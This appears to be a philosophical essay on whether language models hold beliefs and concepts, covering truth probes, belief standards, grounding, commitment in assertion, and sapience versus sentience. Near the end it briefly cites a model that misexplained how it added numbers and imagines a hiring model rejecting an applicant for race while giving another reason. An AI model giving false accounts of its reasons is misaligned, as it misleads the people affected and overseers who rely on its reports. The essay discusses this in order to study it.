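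In another method, Feng and colleagues use separate probes to find the names of people and countries in a text, then a further probe to determine which name goes with which country. The result is a proposition, such as that Greg lives in Italy, rather than just a list containing "Greg" and "Italy". A similar method might show whether a model represents Anna or Ben as the doctor, but researchers would still have to intervene to find out whether the model uses the information.

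Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it gave Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The edited model also drew a fitting new conclusion, advising people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when later researchers gave a model edited this way the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed that the tower was in Rome would probably think of it when asked about towers there, so the edit seems to have changed less than a change of belief would.

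Chalmers doesn't require a system to have a mind before we interpret it in this way. He proposes a broader category of "generalized" propositional attitudes, and thinks that a thermostat may have them, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. Engineers could then use goals and representations to predict what a system will do without first deciding whether it has beliefs. But a successful thought log would then not show that the system has the concepts in it. A thermostat's log could contain the word "degrees" although the thermostat has no concept of a degree. Chalmers treats the search for genuine beliefs as a separate project, and expects disputes about it to be partly verbal because there are several notions of belief.

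### A mark for truth

A feature labelled "poison" would presumably be active both for "Death caps are poisonous" and for "Death caps are not poisonous". A model that believed the first sentence would have to treat the two differently. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein therefore ask whether a model internally marks sentences as true or false and uses the mark when generating text.

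They look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what people believe work badly. If you want to know whether someone thinks rain is more likely than snow, you can offer her a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it may not care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for a belief-like representation, each of which a model can meet to some degree:

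| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The marks are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer |
| Coherence | A sentence and its negation get opposite marks, and rephrasing a sentence doesn't change its mark |
| Uniformity | The marks work in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers |
| Use | The model relies on the marks, as it would on beliefs, to produce its output |

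A probe's accuracy alone can be misleading. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that separated true sentences from false ones with high accuracy. Their sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences about common facts, the accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, close to chance, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently picked up something that correlated with truth only in the original set.

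Truth raises the same problem as poison and red caps. Requiring coherence rules out some candidates but leaves others. A mark for what most Westerners believe would be fairly coherent, and might be more useful than a mark for truth to a model that predicts what people write. A mark for what is true in a story would also be coherent. While processing *Snow White*, a model could mark "The apple is poisoned" as true without believing anything about a real apple.

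Some of the standards concern the interpreters as much as the model. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement that makes a representation useful to researchers, and they expect what satisfies it to change as methods improve. They cite weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found cases where the direction for truth seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. But a person's beliefs would still be hers if neurologists had to read each one differently. If a model fails the uniformity standard, we learn mainly that its beliefs would be hard to read. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would still have beliefs in some sense.

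Herrmann and Levinstein chose accuracy partly for practical reasons. A model trained on books that all called a harmless mushroom deadly could reasonably believe it was deadly. They consider requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but reasonableness is harder to test, and true beliefs do more to explain a model's successes.

The standard of use bears most directly on whether a belief is the model's own. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true, and altered the activations that seemed to encode truth. Herrmann and Levinstein count it as evidence of use if the model systematically does worse after such a change. But the model would also do worse if those activations merely made the word "True" or "False" more likely.

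Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a harder test. Someone who wants to stay dry asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and it recommends the umbrella. Researchers then shift the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and it recommends the newspaper. A bias towards the word "False" wouldn't explain this answer. Which answer counts as right should also depend on the model's goal, because a model that aims to deceive people also does better with true beliefs but says different things.

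### The parrot's opposite

A model could pass these tests without ever having responded to an umbrella. If it trained only on text, it has learned to move from sentences about umbrellas to other sentences, and it is in the opposite position from the parrot:

| | Responds directly to red things | Moves from "red" to other claims |
|---|---|---|
| Trained parrot | yes | no |
| Model with only text | no | yes |
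| Person who sees red things | yes | yes |

Sellars's theory of observation requires both reliable responses and inferences. Brandom explains that, for Sellars, neither counts as a move in a language without the other. A model with only text would therefore fail because it lacks responses to the things its inferences are about, unlike the parrot, which fails because it makes no inferences.

Not every concept needs a direct use, and "quark" has none. But our inferences about quarks eventually lead to things we can observe, such as an instrument reading, while a model with only text has no such observations of the physical world.

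The model does respond directly to text, however, and can classify a passage as Spanish without inferring this from another sentence. Its concepts of languages and words might therefore meet both of Sellars's requirements, even if its concept of a mushroom meets only one. Mathematics is a less clear case, since numbers can't be perceived. Chalmers notes that theories based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition and democracy, for which theories based on use work better.

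Piantadosi and Hill argued in 2022 that such models don't need a direct connection to things. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, they dismiss worries about grounding (how words or internal states connect with what they are about) by emphasising internal conceptual roles. If a concept's role among other concepts were enough to give it content, a model could in principle learn from books that poison makes people ill, that ill people need doctors, and whatever else the concept of poison involves.

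How far this defence can go depends on which inferences give words their meaning. Simonelli (2023), in *How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist*, notes that philosophers usually take Brandom's theory to include rules for moving from perception to sentences and from sentences to action. Hyperinferentialism leaves these rules out. A text-only model could conform to the rules between sentences, but it can't move from perceiving a mushroom to the sentence "That's a mushroom".

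Rules between sentences also seem unable to settle which things a word refers to. In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like ours except that a different chemical takes the place of water. He argued that "water" refers to H₂O when we use it and to the other chemical when people there use it. Suppose people on both planets wrote the same books before anyone had analysed the liquid, and engineers then trained one model on each planet's books. Both models would make the same transitions between sentences. If only one of them represents H₂O, those transitions can't explain why.

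Chalmers replies that mental states also have narrow content, which depends only on what is inside a system. We could describe both models as representing "the clear liquid around here". This description captures what they have in common and may be enough to predict what they write. But "around here" would have to mean around the people who wrote the books, because nothing in the models picks out any other place.

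Perhaps the writers of the training data supply the connection. According to *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Steffen Koch argues that names in a model's output refer to things because chains of communication link the names to those writers. The essay rejects that explanation and appeals instead to the intentions behind the model's design. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that outputs would need certain intentions behind them to have literal meanings, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions.

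These philosophers disagree about a model's words, but words can have a meaning that whatever produces them doesn't grasp. "Keep off the grass" means something on a sign, although the sign has no concept of grass. If a model's words refer only because of what writers or designers intended, the model may likewise lack the concepts its words express. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* recommends judging models by theories of linguistic content instead of theories of mental content. This may be the right way to find out whether a model's sentences mean anything, but it leaves open whether the model has the concepts that those sentences express.

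Coelho Mollo and Millière propose that tuning can give a model's internal states functions that involve the world, which would connect those states to the world through the model itself. If they are right, conceptual role and grounding could explain different things. A model's inferences might explain how it understands poison as harmful, while its training might explain why the relevant state is about poison rather than something else with a similar role.

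Durt, Fuchs and Froese (2023) hold in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience* that models can capture much of the meaning contained in patterns of language use, but that written words are only part of language use. Pictures, tools and feedback could supply some of the rest.

Pictures can let a model respond to an object directly, rather than through descriptions of it. The autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature that was active both for passages about the Golden Gate Bridge and for pictures of it. When researchers amplified this feature, the model talked obsessively about the bridge. Other bridges could activate the feature too, so its label may be too narrow. The model receives only what a camera recorded, though a person also sees the bridge only through the light that reaches her eyes.

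Tools can connect a model's conclusions with action. A model that can run a program it has written may predict that the program will work, see an error message, and revise the program, much as a hungry rabbit changes its expectations when it finds a bush empty. If the model can also read a thermometer over a network, some of its states can depend on the temperature of a room, although it still receives the reading as text. But responding directly to things doesn't guarantee understanding them. The mushroom network takes in photographs, and U is still only a trigger. Pictures and tools help give a model the concept of a mushroom only if they affect the same states it uses to draw conclusions about mushrooms.

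### Who answers for the claim?

Some inferentialists would say that even a model with cameras and tools does not apply concepts in the demanding sense. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, argues that asserting something means undertaking a commitment for which one is answerable. Sambrotta holds that language models' outputs only simulate assertions, because the models undertake no commitments in producing them.

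Sambrotta relies on Brandom's criticism of regularism, the view that following a rule is just behaving regularly. A regular mistake is still a mistake, so how someone regularly uses a word can't by itself determine how she ought to use it. Sambrotta adds that training teaches models which words tend to follow which, and concludes that the norms models respond to are statistical rather than norms of inference.

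That last step is doubtful. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that natural selection favoured our ancestors for leaving descendants, not for believing truths, yet people often track the truth. A system can do something as a means to an end even if nobody trained it to do so. A model might similarly represent what follows from what because this helps it predict text. Finding out whether it does requires examining how the model works, not just what its training rewarded.

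Sambrotta has a stronger case when he says that commitment is a social status. Suppose a model tells a forager that a mushroom is safe, and he falls ill. He can make the model apologise, but Herrmann and Levinstein explain that a standard model begins each new conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier ones. Even if engineers gave it a record of what it had said, it would still be unclear what the model would lose if people stopped trusting it, and the forager would probably hold the company responsible.

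Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tested Claude Sonnet's commitments by asking it whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He then introduced morally loaded words and stipulated an empirical finding that conflicted with one of its premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but Muhammad found that it "does not cleanly own withdrawals". A single exchange is little evidence about language models in general, though the method could work on a larger scale.

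Being answerable also requires some connection between the reasons a speaker gives and the reasons she has. The two can differ, as they did for the model that gave a wrong explanation of how it had added two numbers. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a model that interviews job applicants might reject someone because of race and give a different, acceptable reason. Chalmers suggests "reason logging", which would record which of a model's attitudes led to which others. If the log matched the reasons the model gave when someone challenged it, we would have some evidence that it was defending its own conclusion and not just making up a plausible defence.

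An inferentialist could reply to Sambrotta that answerability comes in degrees. He considers the proposal that models make "proto-assertions", as young children do when they only partly grasp the norms of assertion, but rejects it because he thinks models respond to the wrong kind of norm. That objection depends on the doubtful step about training. An inferentialist could also reply that inference doesn't require assertion. The rabbit has a map without ever having to defend it to other rabbits, and some of a model's states could likewise serve as premises even if the model never asserts anything.

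### Sapience and sentience

Brandom distinguishes sapience, the capacity to apply concepts and so to understand, from sentience, the kind of awareness people share with parrots. Sambrotta takes sentience in this sense to be a form of conscious awareness, which thermostats and land mines lack. The requirement that a response serve as a premise applies to sapience. Brandom notes that whether the responder is a sentient animal or an artifact that merely responds makes no essential difference to Sellars's theory of observation. The theory was not meant to test for feeling, so a machine could satisfy it without showing that it felt anything.

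Other philosophers separate intelligence from feeling on different grounds. Jonathan Birch, quoted in Freethink's *If we want artificial "superintelligence," it may need to feel pain*, says that AI might surpass human intelligence "without any underlying sentience at all". Schneider, in *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, denies that the linguistic abilities of systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini are a reason to think they are conscious. Chalmers thinks consciousness would be harder to infer from a system's computations than its beliefs or goals, because we would also need a theory of how such processes give rise to consciousness.

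If moral standing depends on the capacity to suffer, a parrot may have moral standing even if it can't conclude anything from "That's red". A model's ability to draw conclusions about pain would not show that it could be in pain. Someone could hold that reasoning alone gives such a model moral standing, but would need a separate argument for that view.

Sambrotta says the view that sapience presupposes sentience is widespread, and cites Ryan Simonelli's 2026 article *Sapience without sentience* for the opposing view. If the widespread view is right, evidence that a model understands is also evidence that it feels. But someone confident that the model feels nothing could use the same view to argue that it doesn't understand. Swapping more features wouldn't settle whether understanding requires feeling, because people could accept every result and still disagree about it.
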